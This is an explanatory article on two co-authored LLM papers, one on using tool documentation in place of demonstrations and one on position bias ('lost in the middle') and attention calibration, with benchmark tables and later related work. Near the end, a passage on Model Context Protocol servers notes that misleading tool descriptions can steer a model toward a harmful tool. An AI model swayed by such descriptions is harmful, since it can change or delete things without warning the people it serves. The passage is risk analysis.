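# Alex Ratner's co-authored papers on tool documentation and position bias in large language models

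## The two papers and the ideas they rest on

Alex Ratner is a computer scientist who runs Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating artificial intelligence, and holds an affiliate post at the University of Washington. He co-authored two papers on how large language models use the material people give them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It answers by continuing the prompt, which is all the input it receives, including any instructions, documents and examples.

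Both papers concern what goes into a prompt. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed that an LLM can learn to use software from its manual, without worked examples. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) asked why LLMs overlook information in the middle of a long prompt, linked this to how the models distribute attention, and tried to correct it.

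### Authors and venues

Cheng-Yu Hsieh, of the University of Washington, led both papers while a student researcher at Google Cloud AI Research. The last two names on each are Ranjay Krishna, also of Washington, and Tomas Pfister of Google. A footnote marks them as equal contributors, which in this field usually means they shared the senior role. Ratner is fifth of eight authors on the first paper and eighth of eleven on the second. Readers can tell little about a person's contribution from a middle place in the list, so the claims are best read as the group's rather than Ratner's own.

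The 2023 paper is a preprint on arXiv, an open repository where researchers post work without waiting for peer review. Hsieh and colleagues published the 2024 paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a volume tied to that year's conference in Bangkok. Its title begins with "Found in the Middle", as do the titles of two other papers from 2024. The "Ratner et al., 2023" in the 2024 paper's citations refers to Nir Ratner, a different researcher.

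Ratner listed the University of Washington as his affiliation on both papers, but his main job is at Snorkel AI, where he is co-founder and chief executive (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Snorkel AI's biography of him, *Alex Ratner*, gives his university title as affiliate assistant professor, and the university's *Affiliate Faculty* page lists him among many people who work mainly elsewhere.

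Ratner's earlier research dealt with training data. On his site, he describes letting users write short rules that label examples automatically, instead of labelling them by hand. Snorkel AI now sells finished datasets and the scoring guides that reviewers use to grade AI output. In *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Ratner about the company's grants for open benchmarks.

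### How a language model uses a tool

In this literature, a tool is a program, a command or another model that an LLM can call to do part of a task. Most of the 2023 experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, the text-only LLM then behind ChatGPT. It could not edit a photograph itself, but it could write instructions for software that does.

Suppose someone supplies a photograph and asks to replace the bench in it with a blue sofa, a request that Hsieh and colleagues tried. The LLM acts as the planner. It takes in the request together with some information about the available tools, and writes a short program along these lines:

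```
BOX0   = BETTERLOC(image=IMAGE, object='bench')
OBJ0   = BETTERSEG(image=IMAGE, box=BOX0)
IMAGE0 = REPLACE(image=IMAGE, object=OBJ0, prompt='blue sofa')
RESULT(var=IMAGE0)
```

The first line finds the bench and returns a box around it. The second traces the bench's outline inside the box, the third paints a sofa over the outlined area, and the last returns the picture. Ordinary software, called the environment, runs the program's lines in order and passes each result to the next. The planner, which never touches the image, only picks the tools, puts them in a workable order and fills in the arguments. It can get any of these wrong even when every tool works perfectly. "Program" is a loose word here, since for other tasks the planner's output is a series of terminal commands.

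BETTERLOC is the experiment's name for GroundingDINO, an object detector that was new in 2023, so the planner could not have learned what BETTERLOC is during training. The prompt has to provide this information, and there are two common ways to do it.

One is a demonstration, a worked example that pairs a task with the correct sequence of tool calls. If a prompt contains the bench request and its four lines, followed by a new request to swap a lamp for a plant, the bench example is the demonstration. The LLM has to work out by analogy which parts of it apply to the new request.

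The other is documentation, which describes what one tool does and how to call it, without reference to a particular task. The entry for BETTERLOC gives its purpose, its inputs (an image and some text), its output (a box) and when to use it. The entry also explains that a single call can look for several objects if full stops separate their names, a detail the bench example doesn't show.

Documentation and demonstrations overlap somewhat. The manual entries contain sample calls, and the two-line sample for BETTERSEG uses BETTERLOC to supply the box, which is already part of a plan. The 2023 paper does without demonstrations in the sense that its documentation doesn't include a complete solution to a user's request. Researchers call a prompt with no demonstrations zero-shot, and one with a handful of them few-shot.

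Demonstrations were the standard method when Hsieh and colleagues wrote. They objected that somebody has to choose the demonstrations, that no principled way of choosing exists, and that earlier studies had found LLMs sensitive to the choice. The difficulty grows with the number of tools. One tool set in the paper has 20 members, which form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples but need only 20 manual entries. An LLM can generalise from a few examples, so it does not need one for every combination, but someone must still choose those few, and with hundreds of tools most will appear in none of them. Manuals usually exist already, because the people who build software tend to write them. Hsieh and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts with documentation came close to few-shot prompts on some established tests and did much better than demonstrations alone on a large set of unfamiliar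 commands.

### Context windows, retrieval and attention

Manuals are long, and an LLM can take in only a limited number of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which it splits text. This limit is called its context window. Early models of the current type often had context windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens during training, partly because the computation required by the standard design grows with the square of the text's length. By 2023, some commercial models accepted 100,000 tokens.

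A larger context window does not remove the need to select what goes into the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents that may be relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the LLM can use facts that were not in its training data. In the 2023 paper, these documents were manual entries for 200 commands. They would not all fit in one prompt, so a keyword search picked the ten most relevant for each question. Because search is imperfect, it usually returns a mix of useful and irrelevant documents. Experiments on RAG often simplify this mix to one gold document, which contains the answer, and several distractors, which do not.

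How much the LLM relies on each document depends on its attention mechanism. LLMs of this kind produce an answer one token at a time. Before each new token, the mechanism assigns a weight to every earlier token, which sets how much that token influences the prediction. If the weights did not depend on content or position, each of 20 equally long documents would receive a twentieth of the total attention given to the documents.

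A real model computes such weights many times, using parallel units called heads in each of its successive layers. In the 2024 paper, Hsieh and colleagues averaged the weights over each document's tokens and over all heads and layers to get one figure per document. They cautioned that attention weights tend to correlate with what a model goes on to write, but that this does not establish that the weights cause it.

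### The lost-in-the-middle study

The 2024 paper was an attempt to explain a result from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether a fact's position in the prompt affects an LLM's ability to use it. It later appeared in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*.

They took 2,655 real Google search queries, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, each with a known answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. For every query they assembled a prompt of 10, 20 or 30 short passages. One passage, the gold document, contained the answer. The rest were distractors that a search system had ranked as highly relevant but that did not contain the answer, which made them harder to rule out than random text. They then changed only the position of the gold document. They counted a response as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

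The percentages of correct answers for 20 documents were as follows. "No documents" means that the model answered from memory, and "gold alone" means that it received only the passage with the answer.

| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
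| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the gold document, the one containing the answer, moved from first place to tenth. It recovered less than half of that loss when the document moved to last place, so a plot of accuracy against position forms a lopsided U. When the gold document was in the middle, the model did slightly worse than it did with no documents at all.

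That last finding became the best-known part of the study, but in this table it holds only for GPT-3.5-Turbo; the other three models always did better with the documents than without them. The size of the dip also varied widely. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct moved by less than five points between their best and worst positions, while LongChat-13B barely recovered when the gold document was near the end. Distractors lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score even in the most favourable arrangement, with the gold document first, where it scored 12.5 points below its result with the gold document alone.

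Liu and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Search results usually put the best first, so a model might have learned to rely on the top of a list. They shuffled the distractors, told the model that the order was random, and still got the U-shaped curve. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a window four times as long produced an almost identical curve. The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions was not responsible either, at least not by itself, since MPT-30B showed the pattern both before and after it. Model size did seem to matter. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), was biased towards only the end of the prompt, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions were biased towards both ends.

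As a simple remedy, they also tried putting the question before the documents as well as after them, so that the model would know what to look for as it processed each passage. On an artificial task, finding the value that belonged to a random key in a list of 300, this raised the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo from 45.6% in its worst position to a perfect score. On the question-answering task it changed very little. The prompts in the 2024 paper also have the question at both ends, and the position effect still appears.

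These percentages describe models from 2023, several generations behind those now in use. The method of moving one document while keeping the rest fixed has outlasted them, as has the name for the effect. The broader term is position bias, a change in a model's behaviour caused by where information appears in the prompt, not by its content. Liu and colleagues called their search for causes preliminary. In the 2024 paper, Hsieh and colleagues continued that search inside the model and found that attention weights also follow a U-shaped curve.

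### Reliability

Reliability here means giving correct results consistently when irrelevant features of the prompt change. Liu and colleagues set a similar standard for long prompts. They wrote that anyone who claims a model uses long prompts robustly has to show that the position of the information hardly affects its performance, for instance by showing a small gap between its best and worst cases.

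The gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions doesn't show how accurate the model is. MPT-30B-Instruct had a narrow gap of 4.5 points, but its best score in the table is only 2.5 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst. A model can have a small gap because it is mediocre at every position, and a correction can narrow the gap by lowering accuracy at the good positions.

Both papers examine a feature of the prompt that affects the model's output when it ought not to. In the 2024 paper, that feature is the order of the documents. Order can carry information when a list is ranked, and Hsieh and colleagues concede that a preference for documents at the beginning and end may suit some tasks. In the 2023 paper, the feature is the choice of demonstrations. A demonstration carries real information about the task, but it should not matter which of several sound examples the prompt writer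 happened to pick.

The two remedies also interact. Replacing demonstrations with documentation removes one arbitrary choice, but documentation for many tools makes a long prompt. Most of the 2023 experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo as the planner. Of the four models in Liu and colleagues' tests, it had the largest difference in performance between when a fact was at the start of a long prompt and when the same fact was in the middle.

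## Prompt experiments comparing documentation with demonstrations

The 2023 experiments vary whether the prompt contains documentation and how many demonstrations it contains. Hsieh and colleagues tested combinations of these settings, from prompts with neither aid to prompts with both, on six tasks, mostly with gpt-3.5-turbo as the planner. They report scores for four tasks and a handful of worked examples for the other two, image editing and video tracking.

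### Three established benchmarks

ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, some about a picture. The planner had seven tools for it, including a search engine and a program that reads text in images. TabMWP consists of maths problems about tables, and the planner had nine tools for it. In NLVRv2, the planner must decide whether a statement about two photographs is true. The 20 tools for this task come from VisProg, an earlier system in which an LLM learns from demonstrations to write short image-processing programs.

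The table gives the percentages of correct answers. Chameleon, in the last column, is another earlier system. Its prompts pair short tool descriptions with demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Neither aid | Documentation only | Earlier system with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 78.25 | 79.91 | 79.20 (Chameleon) |
| TabMWP | 84.13 | 92.69 | 93.88 (Chameleon, 16 demonstrations) |
| NLVRv2 | 0 | 63.40 | 69.1 (VisProg, 12 demonstrations) |

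Documentation added less than two points on ScienceQA, too small a gain to support a strong conclusion. TabMWP provides better evidence, because documentation added more than eight points there and brought the planner's score close to that of a system with 16 demonstrations.

On NLVRv2, the planner scored 0 without documentation or demonstrations. It had no way of knowing the names of VisProg's functions, so presumably none of its programs ran. (Random guessing would get half of these true-or-false questions right, so a score well below 50 suggests broken programs.) Documentation alone raised the score to 63.4. Two randomly chosen demonstrations, without documentation, gave 43.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points between choices. Hsieh and colleagues had criticized this sensitivity to the choice of examples, but it fell quickly as demonstrations were added. Four demonstrations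 gave 66.5 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and twelve gave 69.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. On this benchmark, four demonstrations therefore worked slightly better than documentation alone, almost regardless of which four were chosen.

### The LLM Cloud CLI test

Four demonstrations can help a lot when there are 20 tools. To test a set of 200, Hsieh and colleagues built a benchmark called the LLM Cloud CLI. They took 200 text commands that engineers use to control Google's cloud services and renamed them so that the planner could not simply reproduce them from memory. The command `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. They then assembled 50 questions that each take at least two commands to answer. One question is how to deploy a machine-learning model saved on a local computer, which requires copying the file to the cloud and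 then registering it as a new version of the model.

For the documentation, the researchers downloaded Google's own manual pages, stripped out the web formatting and applied the same renaming. They kept irrelevant text such as links because real manuals contain it. A keyword search picked ten entries per question, giving most weight to words that are common in one entry and rare in the others. The researchers cut the results to at most 600 words, and the planner wrote its commands from that text. The scores therefore depend on the search as well as the planner's reading, because the planner had to guess when the search missed the right entry.

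The score is F1, which penalises both missing commands and superfluous ones. Suppose the correct answer has two commands, and the planner writes three, of which one is right. Its precision, the share of its commands that are correct, is 1/3. Its recall, the share of the required commands that it produced, is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

Hsieh and colleagues averaged the scores over the 50 questions. The results for gpt-3.5-turbo follow, with the score for the best set of demonstrations in brackets.

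| Demonstrations | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.18 (0.21) | 0.44 (0.47) |
| 10 | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.44 (0.48) |
| 15 | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.49) |

Even the best set of demonstrations scored only half as high as documentation alone. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored lower but showed the same pattern, with 0.02 when given neither documentation nor demonstrations, at most 0.05 on average with demonstrations, and 0.37 with documentation.

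In one of the paper's cases, demonstrations failed on a question that required the planner to set a port number. They covered copying data but not this option, and the planner wrote `-P`, as in the familiar Linux command `scp`, instead of `--port`. With the manual in the prompt, the planner used the correct option and also identified that it had to create a topic before sending messages to it.

It is less clear whether demonstrations help when the prompt already includes documentation. On average, they lowered the score slightly. The best sets of demonstrations raised it to between 0.47 and 0.49, but with 50 questions some of that gain may be luck, and a prompt writer cannot know in advance which set will work best.

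An F1 of 0.45 is also far from dependable, since one wrong line in a sequence of cloud commands can make the whole task fail. A completely correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores below 0, so an average of 0.45 means the planner got at most 22 of the 50 questions entirely right.

Scores rose as Hsieh and colleagues lengthened the documentation extracts up to 600 words, and fell beyond that. They attributed the drop to the general difficulty that LLMs have with long text and expected newer models to overcome it, but left the question to later research. Models' tendency to pay more attention to the beginning and end of a prompt could be part of the cause, though neither paper tested this. Another possibility is that longer extracts contained more irrelevant text.

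### Image editing and video tracking

Hsieh and colleagues reported no scores for the two remaining tasks. One involved the bench and the blue sofa, and the other was to track a cat in a video. The planner wrote a program that finds the cat in the first frame, outlines it, and passes the outline to XMem, a tracking model released too recently to be in gpt-3.5-turbo's training data. The sofa and cat programs duplicate Grounded-SAM and Track Anything, two pipelines that human programmers had just published. Hsieh and colleagues saw a "potential for automatic knowledge discovery" in this result.

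That seems too generous. The two-line BETTERSEG sample already supplies the first two steps. The tracker's entry specifies an object from the first frame as its input and explains how to extract a frame. The planner still had to join these pieces, which is a real achievement without demonstrations, but the manual had already put most of them in order. A few successful pictures also don't show how often the planner failed.

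### Usage examples inside the documentation

VisProg came without documentation, so Hsieh and colleagues wrote their own. Their documentation for NLVRv2 is more helpful than many manuals. The entry for the function that answers questions about an image has three sample calls. The entry for EVAL, which evaluates logical expressions, has a note showing one correct and one incorrect way to combine two answers and return the result. They appear to have written the note after seeing a planner make that mistake. A planner that copies the correct version already has the closing lines of a typical NLVRv2 program.

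For ScienceQA, Hsieh and colleagues reused Chameleon's tool descriptions but found that the image captioner was often inaccurate, so here too they added guidance by hand, a warning to avoid the captioner "unless necessary". The warning was sensible and could account for much of the 1.66-point gain, but it came from experience with the tool, which a developer's new manual would lack. So on two of the three established benchmarks, "documentation only" means documentation plus some hand-made help. The LLM Cloud CLI is a cleaner test because its documentation pages were unedited.

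Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, studied 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Looking up the documentation improved the models' results by 83% to 220%, and example code contributed more than descriptions or lists of parameters. However, in most of their tests, the example in the documentation was the one they had built the task from, with the answer line included. They did this on purpose, to find the upper limit, but it heavily favours examples in the comparison.

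*PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison. Its system has an LLM try out a tool, observe which calls succeed, and turn those into demonstrations. The system then uses the demonstrations to test and rewrite the documentation. The paper evaluates the demonstrations and the rewritten documentation separately on StableToolBench, a set of 790 requests involving 2,479 real web services. The figures are the percentages of requests that a second LLM judged solved.

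| Model | Original documentation | Rewritten documentation | Original plus demonstrations | Rewritten plus demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 55.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-70B | 63.1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

Demonstrations helped every model here, and helped more than better documentation did. On a second benchmark of simpler function calls, demonstrations also beat better documentation for two of the three models, and combining the two was again best for all three. Demonstrations may have failed in 2023 mainly because they covered too few commands. Fang and colleagues generated examples for each tool the model might need, whereas the LLM Cloud CLI test used at most 15 demonstrations for 200 commands, so most commands had none.

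Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a feature that lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's definition. In the company's internal tests, these examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Anthropic expects them to help most when a tool has nested inputs or many optional fields, and little when it has one simple input. Examples can show which optional fields usually go together, which is tedious to explain in words. Anthropic had earlier advised developers to "prioritize descriptions over examples". Its newer guidance still puts detailed descriptions first but suggests adding sample inputs for complex tools.

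### Tools that the model cannot recognise

The LLM Cloud CLI has a different weakness, which is that renaming changed only some of the words and none of the logic. `gcloud config set project` became `llmcloud config set project`, and the answer to the question about deploying a model keeps the original verb `create` and Google's `gs://` prefix for storage addresses. gpt-3.5-turbo was probably trained on Google's commands, so it could have combined that knowledge with the manual.

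What the model remembered from training was not enough on its own. Scores with demonstrations averaged below 0.2, even though the demonstrations also showed the new prefixes. But documentation may help less with a tool that works unlike any the model has seen, because the model would have no relevant memory to combine with it.

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, came closer to testing that. They gave ordinary functions, such as one that fetches the weather, meaningless names and removed their documentation. GPT-5 completed 95% of the tasks when it had the full documentation. It completed none when it had a true description of each function but no information about the parameters, because it kept calling the functions without any inputs.

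In a second test, GPT-5 played chess by choosing at each turn among engines of beginner, intermediate and advanced strength. It always picked the strongest engine when given documentation, but did so only 25% of the time without it, less often than by chance. Documentation had much less effect on a third task, finding obscure facts with a set of specialised search tools and a general one, where GPT-5 needed good queries as well as knowledge of what each tool covered. Accuracy was 21.8% without documentation and 27.8% with it.

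Hallinan and colleagues also had an LLM write the missing documentation by observing the tools in use. This raised GPT-5's score from 0 to 86% on the functions without parameter information. It barely helped with the chess engines of different strengths, where the model chose the best one 29% of the time. Trial and error reveals an input's format much more readily than it reveals which of three engines is best, since all three return legal moves.

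### Incomplete descriptions and automatic rewriting

Most tools have some documentation, but its contents vary widely. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of 24,955 tools in 14 research datasets and found 17 kinds of information. Every dataset gave each tool's name and purpose, but only four included usage examples and only two gave the conditions or restrictions on calling a tool.

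Gaps of this kind reduce accuracy. When Fang and colleagues randomly deleted half of the parameter descriptions in their simpler benchmark, GPT-3.5 fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and GPT-4o from 92.4% to 88.7%. But more information is not always better. Lu and colleagues added or removed one kind of information at a time, and each change raised or lowered the success rate by an average of 6.34 percentage points. In a comparison of three models on the same tasks, 12 of the 17 kinds helped one model and hurt another. For example, removing the labels that mark a parameter as optional made GPT-4o worse and Claude Haiku 4.5 better by 7.5 points. These results weaken the case for documentation as a neutral alternative to demonstrations, because somebody still has to choose what to include, and the best choice depends on the model.

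Several groups have tried having an LLM make that choice. Lu and colleagues' system analyzes an agent's failures on tasks with known answers, then adds, removes or rewrites parts of the documentation. The edits nearly doubled the average success rate on new tasks and took about 13 minutes per tool. Success depends heavily on which model does the editing. On data-analysis tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 56% of the time with documentation edited by Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 21% of the time when GPT-4o did the editing.

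Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, wanted to avoid repeating such trials for every new tool. They trained a small model on improved descriptions of 991 tools and had it rewrite the descriptions of tools it had not been trained on. One tool returns the year a scientific work appeared. Given the original description, an agent asked about Newton's law of gravitation entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. Once the description specified a full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

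With the new descriptions, GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of the multi-step requests in StableToolBench, up from 33.5%. On single-step requests it gained only 1.5 points. The advantage was largest when Guo and colleagues added up to 150 tools to the list the agent chose from, which fits the 2023 finding that documentation matters most when there are many tools. The gains are smaller for newer models on well-documented functions. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.4 points on one such test, reaching 86.4%.

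Results were more modest in a deployment at Microsoft. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied a group-chat assistant that passes each request to one or more of nine skills, such as email, calendar or web search, based on their descriptions. They replaced the hand-tuned descriptions one at a time with automatically generated ones and ran 372 test requests written by staff. F1 was 79.4% with the hand-tuned descriptions and averaged 79.2% with the automatic ones, a difference within the noise. For the one skill they timed, manual tuning took 120 minutes and the automatic process took 3.8.

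One rewrite based on a list of wrongly routed requests did as well as repeated rounds of rewriting. Descriptions that an LLM wrote from only a skill's name already reached 78.4%. With nine skills, careful wording could evidently add little, and all these methods fell about a fifth short of a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to overlap between skills. If two skills can both answer a request, no description will settle which one should, and the developers have to change what each skill covers.

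### Wrong descriptions and safer tool use

In an appendix, Hsieh and colleagues hoped that documentation could guide LLMs to use tools more safely, in line with their intended purpose. Their warning about the image captioner shows how this might work, but it depends on the documentation being true.

Many LLMs now use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets anyone publish a server offering tools. The model receives a tool's name, description and input format, but not its code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 of these servers and had gpt-4o-mini compare the descriptions with the code. It flagged parameters given the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, undeclared behaviour in 931 and side effects left out in 773. These counts depend on gpt-4o-mini's judgement, but the problem would be common even if half of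 them were mistaken. A planner that follows such a description faithfully can still change or delete something without any warning in the prompt.

Descriptions also affect which tool the model picks. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-4o-mini a choice between tools with identical code and different descriptions. It chose tools with a clear statement of purpose 17.8% of the time, and tools with a poor one 6.2% of the time. When servers competed, the one with the best description was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This effect helps developers who write honest descriptions, but it equally helps anyone who wants a model to choose a harmful tool, since the publisher of a server writes its description.

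Automatic rewriting does not remove this risk and can add to it. Guo and colleagues' model works from the existing description and input format, without running the tool. They acknowledge that it may invent restrictions the server does not enforce, and that they have not systematically measured how often it does so.

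## Measuring and correcting attention by position

Hsieh and colleagues studied attention in Vicuna because they needed a model whose weights they could inspect. Vicuna has 7 billion parameters and a context window of about 16,000 tokens. It answered the search queries that Liu and colleagues had used, with 20 documents in each prompt. Hsieh and colleagues analyzed the questions it got wrong when the gold document was tenth in the list.

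The U-shaped curve in Vicuna's attention remained after the researchers shuffled the documents, so it did not come from the content of the documents at the two ends. Content also had some effect. The tenth position received clearly more attention when it held the gold document than when shuffling had put another document there.

To connect attention with the answers, they identified the document that shared the most distinctive words with each wrong answer. In 526 of 712 cases, or 74%, that document was in the half of the list that received more attention. This suggests a link, but Vicuna often drew its wrong answers from the first document, which tends to receive a lot of attention anyway. Anything that made the model favour the start of the prompt would produce a similar figure, whether or not it worked through attention. A better test is to change the attention and see whether the answers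 improve.

### Attention as relevance plus position

Changing it sensibly requires separating the part due to the document from the part due to its position. Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the two simply add up:

```
attention(document, position) = relevance(document) + bias(position) + noise
```

They tested this on 100 questions with 20 documents each. If one document gets more attention in first place than in tenth, other documents should too, and this held in 83% of comparisons. If document A gets more attention than document B in one position, it should also do so in another, and this held in 72%. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. They also measured the difference in attention between A and B at one position and again at another. The two sets of differences had a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean that both sets were in the same order.

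So the separation works roughly, but these checks don't prove the formula. Rank correlation ignores size, so if every difference between documents shrank by half in the middle of the prompt, the correlation would still be perfect even though the formula would be wrong. A version in which position multiplies attention instead of adding to it scored 0.75, almost the same as the additive version. The checks also don't show that the "relevance" term measures relevance to the question. A document with unusual punctuation might attract attention wherever it is placed, and none of the three checks would detect this.

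### Subtracting a dummy document

If the formula holds, a dummy document can reveal the bias. The researchers put the same dummy text in each position in turn and record how much attention it receives. For position k, leaving out the noise:

```
attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k)
attention(dummy, k)    = relevance(dummy)    + bias(k)
difference             = relevance(document) - relevance(dummy)
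```

Subtracting the dummy's attention from the document's removes the position bias. The result, called the document's calibrated attention, is off by the dummy's own relevance, which is unknown. This doesn't affect ranking because the error is the same for every document.

It doesn't matter for the next step either, in which calibrated scores become shares of attention. Hsieh and colleagues used the softmax function, which divides each score s by a constant t, called the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the total:

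```
share of document i = exp(s_i / t) / sum over all documents j of exp(s_j / t)
```

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor, so the dummy's relevance cancels.

Here is an invented example with three equally long documents, in units of 0.00001. The paper's temperature of 0.00005 is 5 of these units.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
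|---|---|---|---|
| Attention received | 50 | 22 | 30 |
| Dummy's attention in the same position | 46 | 10 | 27 |
| Calibrated attention | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| exp(calibrated attention / 5) | 2.23 | 11.02 | 1.82 |
| New share of attention | 15% | 73% | 12% |

Document 2 started with the least attention, 22 of 102 units, but that was more than twice what the dummy received in the same position. The method keeps the total at 102 and gives document 2 about 75 units. It multiplies the weight of every token in the document by about 3.4, so their proportions to one another stay the same. If the dummy had 2 units of relevance, the true scores would each be 2 higher, at 6, 14 and 5, but the shares would not change.

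The softmax also increases the contrast between documents. Document 2's calibrated score is three times document 1's, but its share of attention is five times as large. The correction therefore concentrates attention as well as removing the bias. Hsieh and colleagues did not test these effects separately, though they found the results robust to the choice of temperature. They changed only the last 16 of the model's 32 layers, because intervening earlier could make its output unstable.

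### Accuracy before and after calibration

Calibrated attention is much better than raw attention at finding the right document. Hsieh and colleagues placed the gold document in the middle of 20 and counted how often each method ranked it in the top three. Raw attention did so 20.5% of the time, barely above the 15% expected by chance, while calibrated attention did so 68.3% of the time. A common ranking method, which scores each document by how probable it makes the question, reached 58.2%. Vicuna's attention therefore contained usable information about the gold document even when its answers were wrong.

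The researchers also tested calibration on question answering, which is harder than ranking. They used Vicuna and Tulu, another open model with 7 billion parameters, and two sets of questions. NaturalQuestions is the set of Google queries. SynthWiki has 990 questions about invented people, so a model can't answer them from memory, and its distractors are biographies of other invented people. The figures are percentages of correct answers without and with calibration.

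| Questions | Model | Documents | Gold first | Gold in middle | Gold last | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | Vicuna | 10 | 74.4 → 70.8 | 54.8 → 62.6 | 52.0 → 55.8 | 22.3 → 15.1 |
| NaturalQuestions | Vicuna | 20 | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 | 24.6 → 14.7 |
| NaturalQuestions | Tulu | 10 | 70.5 → 71.5 | 48.8 → 57.1 | 49.3 → 63.5 | 21.7 → 14.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | Tulu | 20 | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 | 21.6 → 18.4 |
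| SynthWiki | Vicuna | 10 | 65.2 → 68.6 | 48.7 → 53.8 | 68.6 → 74.1 | 19.9 → 20.3 |
| SynthWiki | Vicuna | 20 | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 | 16.6 → 17.6 |
| SynthWiki | Tulu | 10 | 92.2 → 92.9 | 81.5 → 87.8 | 94.3 → 95.3 | 12.8 → 7.5 |
| SynthWiki | Tulu | 20 | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 | 35.5 → 21.0 |

Accuracy with the gold document in the middle rose by 5 to 15 points in all eight settings, and accuracy in the worst position also rose in all eight. This is the paper's best evidence that attention affects the answers rather than merely correlating with them. The only scores that fell were Vicuna's on NaturalQuestions when the gold document came first. They dropped by 3.5 and 5.5 points because the correction removed a bias that had been helping there.

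With 20 documents, calibration narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions in three of the four settings. The gap widened slightly for Vicuna on SynthWiki, where the last position gained more than the middle. For Vicuna on NaturalQuestions it narrowed by 10 points, but more than half of that came from a lower score at the best position. After calibration, the gaps were still between 15 and 21 points.

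### Comparison with reordering

Another remedy leaves the bias in place and moves the important documents to positions the model uses well. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) introduced one version of this, along with SynthWiki. The model begins its answer, and a program then sorts the documents by the attention they received, with the highest last. Repeating these steps before the model answers in full can help, because a relevant document near the start may move only part of the way to the end on the first sort.

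*LongLLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) ranks documents without measuring attention. It scores each document separately by how predictable the document makes the question, so the score doesn't depend on the original order. The full system also shortens the prompt, but Hsieh and colleagues used only the ranking. The table gives average accuracy over the three positions.

| Setting | No correction | Calibration | Attention sorting | LongLLMLingua order | LongLLMLingua order with calibration |
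|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, Vicuna, 10 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| NaturalQuestions, Vicuna, 20 | 56.6 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| NaturalQuestions, Tulu, 10 | 56.2 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| NaturalQuestions, Tulu, 20 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 47.3 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna, 10 | 60.8 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna, 20 | 52.5 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 67.0 |
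| SynthWiki, Tulu, 10 | 89.4 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu, 20 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.8 |

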